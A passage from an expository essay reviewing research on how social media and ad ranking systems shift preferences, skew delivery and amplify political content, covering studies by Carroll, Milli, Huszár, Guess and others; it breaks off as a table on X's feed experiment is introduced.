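Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a recommender will shift users' preferences before they launch it. Engineers would first train a model of users on old logs of the options each person had and what she chose. The model infers the preferences behind those choices and how those preferences change over time. Engineers would then run the new recommender on the simulated users and see how their preferences shift.

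To judge the result, they need something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues call this a *safe shift*, meaning a change in preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful. They suggest two versions. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, preferences change as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The excess shift is then:

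excess = sum over time of (value of her choices under the preferences she now has − value of the same choices under the safe preferences)

The excess is large if the user enjoys what the system gives her only because the system has changed her preferences. The designer penalises the excess by rewarding the system for choices that she would also have valued under the safe preferences. The table gives Carroll and colleagues' results for simulated users whose preference changes are fully known.

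| System | Value under current preferences | Value under starting preferences | Value under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reaction only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system gets the most engagement, but judged by their original preferences, its users would have been slightly better off without the system. The penalty fixes this but reduces engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree. They also chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real platforms.

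A deeper objection is that people sometimes want their preferences to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender that gradually taught him to like them would have done him a favour, but a penalty based on his starting tastes would count the change as harm. Ashton and Franklin propose that systems learn people's preferences about their own preferences, though they concede that a system might then manipulate those too. The objection seems right if safe shifts are treated as an ideal, but it is fairly weak if they are used as a warning for engineers to look more closely, which is mostly how Carroll and colleagues present them.

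### But most feeds look only one step ahead

X's published formula has no term for what a user will do next month, so it doesn't reward changing a user now to affect what they do later. This is a good reason not to read the Q-learning result as a description of X.

A system that optimizes only for the user's next reaction can still change her preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, such a system moved users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far. A narrow feed can narrow someone's tastes even if the system isn't rewarded for narrowing them. Companies have also worked on long-horizon training. Carroll and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Evans both cite work at Facebook, and Carroll and colleagues also cite work at YouTube. A company can also introduce a long horizon through its own testing. If it tests two next-reaction rankings and keeps the one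 whose users are more active three months later, it may select the one that changes users more.

None of this shows how much deployed feeds change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The evidence for skewed ad delivery is much stronger because it comes from real ads and real users.

### Once the designer has been told

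When the US housing department sued Facebook over its ads in March 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published such evidence within days. In February 2021, Imana and colleagues still found a skew in job ads.

The skew was "emergent" in both 2019 and 2021 in the sense that nobody wrote a rule sending some jobs to men. But that explains only how the skew began. Once researchers had reported it, Facebook was leaving a known effect in place, as it did with the angry emoji. A few dozen ads may be thin evidence about a whole platform, but Facebook could have run the same comparison on every job ad it sold, and after April 2019 it had little excuse for not doing so.

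*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) describes a system that Meta, formerly Facebook, introduced for housing ads in 2023, after a settlement with the US Justice Department, and later extended to job and credit ads. The system reduces skew by adjusting the bids that Meta makes on an advertiser's behalf. The audit also names education, insurance and healthcare as remaining areas of concern.

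*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the correction makes delivery more even, but that advertisers pay more for each person they reach, so fewer people see an ad on a given budget. The settlement also allows Meta to close a gap by showing housing ads to fewer people overall. The researchers built an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable. Meta's engineers wrote the correction on purpose, and its side effects can't be called emergent now that an audit has measured them.

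Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta in February 2025. The campaign group Global Witness had found that job ads were delivered along gender stereotypes in the Netherlands and five other countries. According to KVIA, a Texas broadcaster, the institute held that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the complaint concerned indirect discrimination, which depends on a practice's effects and does not require intent. The institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. That duty covers discrimination a company would have found by checking, as well as discrimination outsiders have already reported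 to it.

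## What users' feedback contributes

The system that showed lumber jobs mostly to men presumably learned to do so from users' clicks. Companies can therefore defend themselves by saying that a feed only gives people what they want. This is partly true, but what a user does may differ from what she says she wants, and other users and authors also shape her feed.

Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people do, from *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. A model trained on engagement in effect treats a user's reply to a post as a sign that she wants more like it. That is a fair guess when she is answering a friend, but not when she is answering an insult.

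### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues measured the gap between the two in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension recorded the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and covered the screen so that the user didn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed in random order. Because the same people rated both feeds, differences between users cannot explain the results.

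For each post, participants judged which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. For political posts, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other political side, the *out-group*. They then said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the newest-first feed in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings in the newest-first feed varied.

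| Rating | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the out-group, compared with 52% and 38% in the newest-first feed. Readers said the ranked posts made them feel worse about the other side. Because readers can misjudge an author's mood, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the posts, and the results were similar.

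Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, which suggested that they wanted it. But when users rated what they saw, they liked the ranked feed only very slightly more overall, and they liked its political posts less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. The companies' defence therefore has weak support for the feed as a whole and fails for politics, the subject of most complaints.

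The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only a brief period. The newest-first feed is also an imperfect record of what people chose, since they may have followed some accounts only because the ranked feed had shown them those accounts.

### A feed built from stated preferences

If engagement misrepresents what people want, designers could ask them directly. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring roughly twenty posts for each user. A post scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. They then built a new feed from each user's ten highest-scoring posts. These posts were less angry, less partisan, less hostile and happier than those in the ranked feed.

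The drawback of the new feed, which was based on what users said they wanted, was a narrower range of views. The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards users' own side, but about as much towards the other side.

This may be partly because there were only twenty posts to choose from, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were any. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more posts from their own side. But that rule adds a designer's decision about what is good for users to what they asked for.

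*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) gives some reason to think that people do value variety. The researchers asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to build a news feed for an invented person, and the participants gave weight to accuracy and diversity. But it is easier to be principled about somebody else's feed than about one's own, and the researchers had excluded people whose behaviour already matched their stated preferences.

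Asking people what they want to see does not reliably produce a feed they like better. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people and built feeds to match their answers. Participants preferred the new feed 40% of the time and the standard one 38% of the time.

### A user with two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model why people spend time on things they don't value. They compare the user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips, so he refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

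In the model, an impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen, and a reflective self weighs up the whole visit. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each post, that her reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks her impulsive self, so that she views the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

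The expected length and net value of a visit are then:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts she wants, and the second covers those she views after she has had enough. She stays away if the net value would be negative. The table shows the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Posts viewed | Net value to her |
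|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |
| Holds her real interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these feeds keep her for ten posts, but one is worth 10 to her and the other is worth nothing. A company that sees only the length of her visit cannot tell which one it has built. If it keeps making the content more moreish, her visits get longer until she suddenly leaves for good, as heavy users sometimes do.

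The company in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it measures happiness by time spent, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix the feed. Engagement can also mislead when users are not acting on impulse. For instance, a long series of instructional videos can keep someone watching when a short one would have served them better.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same to the user. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05 and every kind of post has a value between 1.95 and 2.05. If the best feed would keep her for five posts, the most engaging feed gives her at most about 0.6 less net value than the best one.

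One objection is that the model assumes the reflective self is the real one. People may say they want serious news because it sounds better than gossip. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting a break into the feed, a test that relies less on what people say. A user who wants to be there will carry on, while one who was only hooked gets a chance to leave. If many people leave at the break, the content is probably moreish.

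### Her reactions and everyone else's

A user's feed depends on other people's reactions, even if she always acts on her considered wishes. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the 715 X users whom Stanford HAI described. They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts, using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a complete reversal.

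| What they compared with users' stated values | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they followed | 0.30 |
| Posts that X's ranking promoted | −0.15 |
| Posts they liked (Democrats, Republicans) | 0.25, 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted (Democrats, Republicans) | 0.41, 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to (Democrats, Republicans) | −0.07, 0.06 |

People followed, liked and reposted content that suited their values, but the ranking promoted content that went slightly against those values. Replies may be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. A user who argued with posts she disliked could have received more of them because of a weight she did not choose and probably did not know about.

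Other people's reactions are another possible explanation. Likes and reposts across the platform matched participants' values less well than participants' own did, and they matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Epstein and colleagues did not test either explanation causally, and their finding about replies rests on very few replies, because they had only 961 labelled reactions in all.

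### How a few active users can steer the rest

*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models how a minority's reactions can shape everybody's feed. In the model, users choose among news items that differ in how close they are to the truth. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a "highlight", such as a like or share, adds a further η (eta), which the designer sets. Popular items appear higher up, where users are more likely to click on them, which makes them more popular still. Users highlight only items close to their own view, and users with extreme views highlight more often, as studies of political sharing on Facebook suggest.

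Suppose a moderate item and an extreme one each get 100 clicks, but the moderate one gets 5 highlights and the extreme one 20. If highlights don't count towards ranking (η = 0), the items tie at 100. If each highlight counts as much as 10 clicks (η = 10), the extreme item leads by 300 to 150 and moves up the feed, where moderate users click on it too. In the researchers' simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. Their measure of the gap between what left-leaning and right-leaning users read rose from 1.8 to 2.8.

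The result reverses if everyone is equally likely to highlight. Moderate users are the majority, so a higher η then moves accurate items up and brings the two sides closer together. The harm therefore requires both a designer who gives highlights heavy weight and users who differ in how readily they highlight. The harm also undermines the claim that the feed gives "people" what they want, because most users get a feed that suits the most active minority.

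Germano and colleagues used the difference-in-differences method to look for this effect after Facebook changed its formula in 2018. In Italy, the share of people holding non-moderate political positions rose by 4.6 percentage points more among those who relied on the internet for political information than among those who didn't. In the United States, it rose by 7.2 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media. These results fit the model but are fairly weak evidence for it. The Italian survey did not record who used Facebook, and the new formula also favoured friends' posts, so highlights may not have caused the increases.

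The model's set of news items never changes, so it doesn't account for authors adapting, as American politicians did when they became less civil on Twitter. Comparing a ranked feed with a newest-first feed can also miss this adaptation, because it affects the posts in both. Suppose 30% of posts are angry before a platform introduces ranking. Authors notice that anger does well, and the share rises to 45%. If the ranked feed then shows 55% angry posts, an auditor comparing the two feeds finds a difference of 10 percentage points, although the share of angry posts users see has risen by 25 points. Milli and colleagues warn that their own comparison may understate the long-run effect for this reason.

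### How far a user can correct her feed

A user who dislikes her feed can try to retrain it, but this may take a lot of effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works. If lively tracks keep her listening twice as long as calm ones, under the paper's model she must refuse more than half of the lively tracks before the system gains by offering her calm ones. Retraining is even harder if the system's defaults are based on other users' tastes, because she must first show that hers are different.

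*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's controls with sock puppets, accounts that researchers run to record what a platform shows them. Each account first watched videos on cooking, fitness or sports betting. After 200 videos, 38% to 45% of its feed was on that topic. The researchers then copied the account's viewing history to several new accounts to try different ways of rejecting the topic from the same starting point.

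In a first test on TikTok, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5% cooking videos. Accounts that skipped them got 16%, and accounts that pressed "Not Interested" got 4.75%, about what a new user would see. In fifteen further runs, five for each topic, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five. TikTok's feed therefore responds to correction, but the button is hidden in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, and many users may never find it.

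Some accounts then began watching the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse when such an account got clearly more videos on the topic than a twin that was still rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

It is debatable whether this is a fault. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well have changed her mind, and a feed that ignored this would be frustrating. But someone trying to stop gambling may watch a betting video in a lapse she regrets, and her earlier "Not Interested" is better evidence of what she wants. Sock puppets are far more consistent than people, so real users probably have less control than these results suggest.

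### When feedback is the user's own choice

A user's reaction counts as her own choice about her feed if she would still have reacted that way had she known how it would change the feed and had an easy way to ask for something else. The Instagram user who ignores everything but dog videos probably meets this condition, but someone who replies to an insult and then gets more insults probably does not. The recovering gambler meets it only if she knows about the button and would still choose to see betting videos.

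A company could check this by telling a sample of users how their replies affect their feeds and seeing whether they then reply less. But even a user who knowingly asks for more quarrels is choosing only for herself, and her replies also affect Ines's feed.

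## Measuring amplification against a baseline

Users choose part of what they see, so an auditor needs some way to measure what the ranking adds. The usual way is to compare the ranked feed with a *baseline feed*, often the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. The *amplification ratio* puts the difference into one number:

amplification ratio = (share of users reached on the ranked feed ÷ share of users reached on the baseline feed) − 1

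If 2% of people with the ranked feed see a senator's posts on a given day, against 1% of people with the baseline feed, the ratio is 2 ÷ 1 − 1 = 1, or 100%. A ratio of 0% means ranking makes no difference to the senator's reach, and a negative ratio means ranking reduces it.

### Seven countries in 2020

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) is the founding study. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the newest-first feed. The researchers, who were Twitter staff and one paid consultant, compared these users with a 4% sample of users on the ranked feed. The newest-first group included nearly two million daily active accounts. A post counted as reaching a user if at least half of it stayed on her screen for half a second.

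The study followed 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking helped the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In the seventh, Germany, the difference could have been due to chance. The gap was widest in Canada, where the ratio was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. Ranking therefore multiplied the Liberals' reach by 1.43 and the Conservatives' by 2.67, which improved the Conservatives' relative position by 87%. In the UK, the ratio was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives, which improved the Conservatives' relative position by 30%. Leaving out top government figures made little difference.

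The gap between two parties' amplification ratios is more informative than either ratio alone. People spent longer on Twitter with the ranked feed, and someone who scrolls further sees more of everything, so some of each party's gain may just reflect longer visits.

Huszár and colleagues found no evidence that ranking favoured the political extremes, although many critics had expected it to. Far-left and far-right parties, such as Germany's AfD and Spain's VOX, generally had lower ratios than moderate parties in the same country. The results for US news were less clear. Under one organisation's media bias ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones. Under another's, the main difference was a low ratio, 10.5%, for the most left-wing outlets.

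All these figures describe Twitter in 2020. The company's owner and ranking model have since changed, so the figures are poor evidence about X today.

### When a party gains more than its politicians

When the researchers calculated a ratio for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. The ratios ranged from below zero to 400%.

This can be consistent with the result for parties, because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians they see, and so depends on how much the politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians, and ranking raises each one's reach from 10% of users to 15%, an amplification ratio of 50%.

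| Audiences on the baseline feed | Audiences on the ranked feed | Party's reach | Party's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people | The same people | 10% to 15% | 50% |
| The same people | Separate | 10% to 30% | 200% |
| Separate | The same people | 20% to 15% | −25% |

In the last row, both politicians gain and their party loses. Ranking could therefore have spread right-wing parties' posts across more people without giving the typical right-wing politician a larger boost. The wide variation within each party may also have hidden a modest difference between politicians.

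The relevant figure depends on the complaint. Someone worried about elections will care how many voters a party reaches. A politician who thinks Twitter suppressed her posts because of her party needs the figures for individual politicians, which do not support her claim.

### Two groups on one platform

*Interference* is the effect of one group's treatment on another group in the same experiment. Twitter users with the newest-first feed followed people who had the ranked feed. If one of those people saw a post because of ranking and reposted it, the post could turn up in a newest-first feed. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the two groups more alike, so their ratios probably understate the true effect.

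That is a reasonable guess about the size of each ratio, but interference could bias the measured gap between parties in either direction. Suppose that ranking reaches 2% of users for each of two parties, and that each would reach 1% if nobody had a ranked feed. Both ratios should be 100%. But the second party's supporters repost more, so its reach on the baseline feed rises to 1.6%, while the first party's rises only to 1.2%. The measured ratios are then 67% for the first party and 25% for the second, although ranking amplified both equally.

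The experiment also could not show what Twitter would have been like without ranking, because nearly everyone else on the platform had a ranked feed and authors had had four years to adapt to it.

The ranked feed also changed over time. Twitter had used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment had helped shape the treatment it was measuring. People in the ranked group could switch ranking off, which probably reduced the difference between the groups a little.

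The study did not identify a mechanism either. It mentions that parties use Twitter in different ways, which might explain the skew, but it did not test this. When Twitter announced the results, it said that the study had identified what was happening and that establishing why was "a significantly more difficult question". Later work has mostly left that question open. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) points out that studies of amplification on X have relied on observed feeds and have not explored the ranking system's internal components. Efstratiou and colleagues report that audits with automated accounts are commonly criticised because a ranking system largely reflects preferences it has learned from users. On this view, an auditor who does not control for users' behaviour cannot say that the algorithm itself favours a kind of content.

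### The ratio on X in 2024

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, measured amplification on X in November 2024, around the US presidential election. They ran 1,120 accounts, used a language model to choose what each account liked and followed, and had every account read both the ranked feed and the newest-first feed. They compared the share of posts of each kind in the two feeds, whereas the Twitter study compared the share of users reached. A ratio of 23% in this study and one of 167% for Canada in the Twitter study are therefore not on the same scale.

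| Kind of post | Share of newest-first feed | Ratio, all accounts | Ratio, left-leaning accounts | Ratio, right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6%* | −1%* | −17% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |

*Could be chance.

A large ratio can come from a small absolute change. Toxic posts had the highest ratio overall, but they were rare to begin with, so ranking added only about 1.5 of them per hundred posts, compared with more than five political posts.

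X's ranked feed increased the share of right-leaning posts by about as much for left-leaning accounts as for right-leaning ones, so it was not simply showing people more posts they agreed with. But the ranked feed includes posts from strangers, while the newest-first feed does not. If strangers' posts lean further right than posts from the accounts people follow, even a random selection from the wider pool would appear to amplify the right. Morosini and colleagues accept that their ratio measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone.

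Researchers also use "amplification" for measures that can rank the same accounts differently. Milli and colleagues measured it for individual accounts by subtracting the number of an author's posts in users' newest-first feeds from the number in their ranked feeds. By this measure, an author who goes from 100 posts to 150 is amplified more than one who goes from 2 to 10, although the first increase is 50% and the second is 400%. This matters for the finding that Twitter amplified Musk most, because differences in counts tend to be larger for accounts that already appear often.

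*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) adapts the Twitter study's formula, using politically balanced accounts as the baseline. The formula compares how often left-leaning or right-leaning accounts see a given author with how often the balanced accounts do. If X boosted Musk's posts equally for everyone, the result would be zero.

### Whether newest-first is neutral

In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) ask, "Amplified relative to what?" They argue that a newest-first feed is not neutral, because it rewards people who post often and has no defence against spam.

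Suppose a user follows two equally interesting authors, one who posts ten times a day and one who posts once. On a newest-first feed, ten of every eleven posts the user sees from the two come from the busy author. If a ranked feed gives them equal space, the busy author has a ratio of −45% and the quiet one a ratio of +450%. An auditor could report that the algorithm massively amplifies the quiet author, or just as reasonably that the newest-first feed had been amplifying the busy one.

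Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, recorded what 463 volunteers saw on Twitter. Their baseline was all the posts they could collect that the accounts each volunteer followed had published over two weeks. They didn't use a newest-first baseline because they regard favouring recent posts as an arbitrary rule and wanted to count its effects as part of the ranking. Relative to their baseline, accounts that published fewer than 1.4 posts a week were amplified by 162%, while those that published more than ten a day were reduced by 22%. About 37% of what the volunteers saw came from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers found no neutral baseline for these posts and didn't calculate their amplification.

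A deeper problem with the newest-first baseline is that past ranking influences whom people follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* demonstrates this with a simulation of 100 accounts. In each round, every account's interests were drawn at random from the same distribution, so no account was more relevant to the others on average. The ranking showed users the posts closest to their own interests, but boosted a few accounts regardless of relevance. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, the researchers compared the ranked feed with a newest-first feed. With a small boost still in place, the boosted accounts had a negative amplification ratio, and even with a very large boost their ratio was barely above zero, because they had gained so many followers that the newest-first feed also showed their posts often.

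This problem especially affects comparisons of the same user's two feeds, because both feeds depend on one list of followed accounts. In the 2024 audit of X, the accounts chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, so those suggestions helped determine the baseline. The original Twitter experiment was somewhat less affected, because its newest-first users had not had a ranked feed since the experiment began. Ranking therefore could not directly influence whom they followed, although Twitter still suggested accounts to them.

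Newest-first is still a useful baseline, because a baseline does not have to be neutral to support a causal claim. If switching people from one feed to another doubles a party's reach, the switch caused the increase even if neither feed is neutral. Neutrality matters when someone calls the difference a bias, because that implies the baseline gave the party the reach it deserved.

The best baseline depends on the question. Stray and colleagues mention a standard textbook algorithm and an earlier version of the platform's own ranking as alternatives to newest-first ranking. For deciding whether a new reply weight made feeds angrier, the earlier version is clearly better than newest-first, because it can differ from the current ranking in that weight alone. On YouTube or Spotify, newest-first is hardly a realistic alternative, because a chronological list of every new item would be no use to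 anybody.

### A baseline drawn from the user's own choices

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose judging each user's feed against what that user has agreed to see. They divide the available posts into content the user has consented to, such as posts from friends and followed pages, and content the platform may inject, such as advertisements and suggested posts. Their default baseline is a random draw from the consented content.

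The auditor needs no access to the code or to real users' data. She runs the ranking system and the baseline on invented users, then applies a statistical test to see whether she can tell the two feeds apart. If she can, the platform fails. In a simple case, each post has a position on a left-right scale and the auditor knows how widely positions vary. The platform then fails if:

(difference between the feeds' average positions)² ÷ variance ≥ (2 ÷ m) × c

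Here m is the number of posts in each feed, and c is a cut-off that depends on how many false alarms the auditor will tolerate. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, c is about 6.63. With 30 posts per feed and a variance of 1, the platform fails if the averages differ by more than about 0.67. If the posts in both feeds vary twice as widely (a variance of 4), the averages can differ by up to 1.33. A platform can therefore move further from the baseline if it shows a wider range of views, which Cen and colleagues count as an advantage.

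With 300 posts per feed, the limit would fall from 0.67 to 0.21, so a platform that passes the test on short feeds may still have a slant that the test would detect on longer ones.

A random draw removes the preference for recent posts, but someone who posts ten times as often still has ten times the chance of appearing. The baseline also reflects any past influence on whom the user follows. Cen and colleagues concede that if a user enjoys conspiracy theories, her baseline will contain them, so a platform can show her plenty of them and still pass the test. They recommend using the test alongside other rules, which seems right because a feed can match a user's choices and still harm her or other people.

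An earlier version of the test uses no baseline feed. In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) compare the same system's output for two invented users, such as two people who are identical except for their sexual orientation. This directly checks whether one trait changes what people see, but it would miss a slant that affects everybody equally.

### What a ratio implies about intent

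An amplification ratio by itself cannot show whether designers intended the amplification. A party could have a ratio of 100% because engineers wrote a rule multiplying its scores, because the model learned that its posts draw replies, or because its supporters are unusually keen to reply. A low ratio does not rule out intent either. In the simulation of 100 accounts, the designers deliberately favoured some accounts, yet the measurement suggested that the ranking was reducing those accounts' reach.

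Twitter argued in its announcement that "all algorithms amplify", and that amplification is a problem if the preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. The distinction is sensible in principle, but most cases involve both. The angry post reached the top of Ines's feed because other users replied to posts like it and because the designer weighted replies five times as heavily as likes. A company could blame almost any skew on users' interactions if it ignored the weights it had given them.

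A ratio can still be evidence of what a company knew. By 2021, Twitter knew that its ranking had given mainstream right-wing parties a larger boost in six countries. It did not know from this whether the boost was unfair or harmful, and it said it needed to find the cause before deciding what to change. If Twitter had then stopped looking for the cause, it could not have claimed that the issue had never come up.

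## Experiments that change real users' feeds

An amplification ratio describes how ranking changes a feed. To measure how the feed affects users, researchers have to change it for a random group and compare them with a group whose feed stays the same. Such an experiment isolates only the effect of what the researchers change, and the best-known experiments changed very different things.

In the invented example of Ines, an angry post topped her feed because of a reply weight of 5, an overestimate of how often she replies, and other users' replies. Switching her to a newest-first feed would remove all three influences, because that feed has no objective or learned model and doesn't use past reactions. The angry post might well drop out of sight, but the switch wouldn't show which of the three had put it at the top. An engineer who cut the reply weight to 1 and changed nothing else would be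 testing a single design choice.

Switching ranking off also leaves something behind. Ines would still follow the same accounts, including any she had discovered through the ranked feed.

### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that Meta and academics ran during the 2020 US election. A random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a newest-first feed for three months, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed.

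People's feeds changed a great deal. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources became more common on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. People also spent much less time on both platforms, and some of them spent more on TikTok and YouTube.

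The researchers found no significant effect on participants' political knowledge, disagreement over issues or *affective polarization*, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Three months without ranking made no detectable difference to these outcomes among people who were already used to it, but this does not show that ranking has no polarising effect.

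Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short and pointed to interference from friends who still had ranked feeds. The changes may also have cancelled out. Seeing fewer uncivil posts may have softened people's views of the other party, while seeing more untrustworthy political posts hardened them. An experiment that makes all the changes at once measures only their combined effect, which can be near zero even when the individual effects are real.

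### Sixty-three emergency changes

The comparison feed also changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election that the original paper did not report. Meta intended these "break-glass" measures to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

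Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one. A rough calculation suggests how much of that gap the emergency changes could explain. If the newest-first share is set at 100, the ranked share is 59. If the emergency changes cut the ranked share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, a gap of 22%. But the drop began around November 3, when 40 of the experiment's 91 days had passed. If the cut applied only from then on, the ranked share would have averaged about 68 without the changes, a gap of 32%. On either assumption, Facebook's ordinary ranking still showed people less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed, though by a smaller margin. The 24% is uncertain because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and election misinformation may have surged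 at the same time.

Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes affect the study's validity as well as its conclusions, although they note that Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. The objection seems stronger against the conclusions than against the experiment. Users were randomly assigned to the two feeds over the same weeks, so the difference between the groups is a real effect of the feed Facebook ran that autumn. But people who blame Facebook's algorithm usually mean the feed it runs the rest of the time, and the experiment is weaker evidence about that feed.

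Bagchi and colleagues also worry that a company could quietly improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it. They do not show that Meta made its emergency changes to influence the research, and the election was a sufficient reason to make them. The changes are better evidence of what Facebook knew. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who claimed that the company later withdrew the measures to promote growth. If the employees are right, Facebook had a way to show people less untrustworthy news and knowingly gave it up.

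### Switching ranking on

On X, switching ranking on had quite different results from switching it off. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a newest-first one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help. That summer they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

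Of the 4,965 people who finished the experiment, roughly a quarter had been using the newest-first feed beforehand. Within this group, comparing people assigned to the ranked feed with those who kept the newest-first feed measures the effect of switching ranking on. The other three quarters had been using the ranked feed, so a similar comparison among them measures the effect of switching ranking off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

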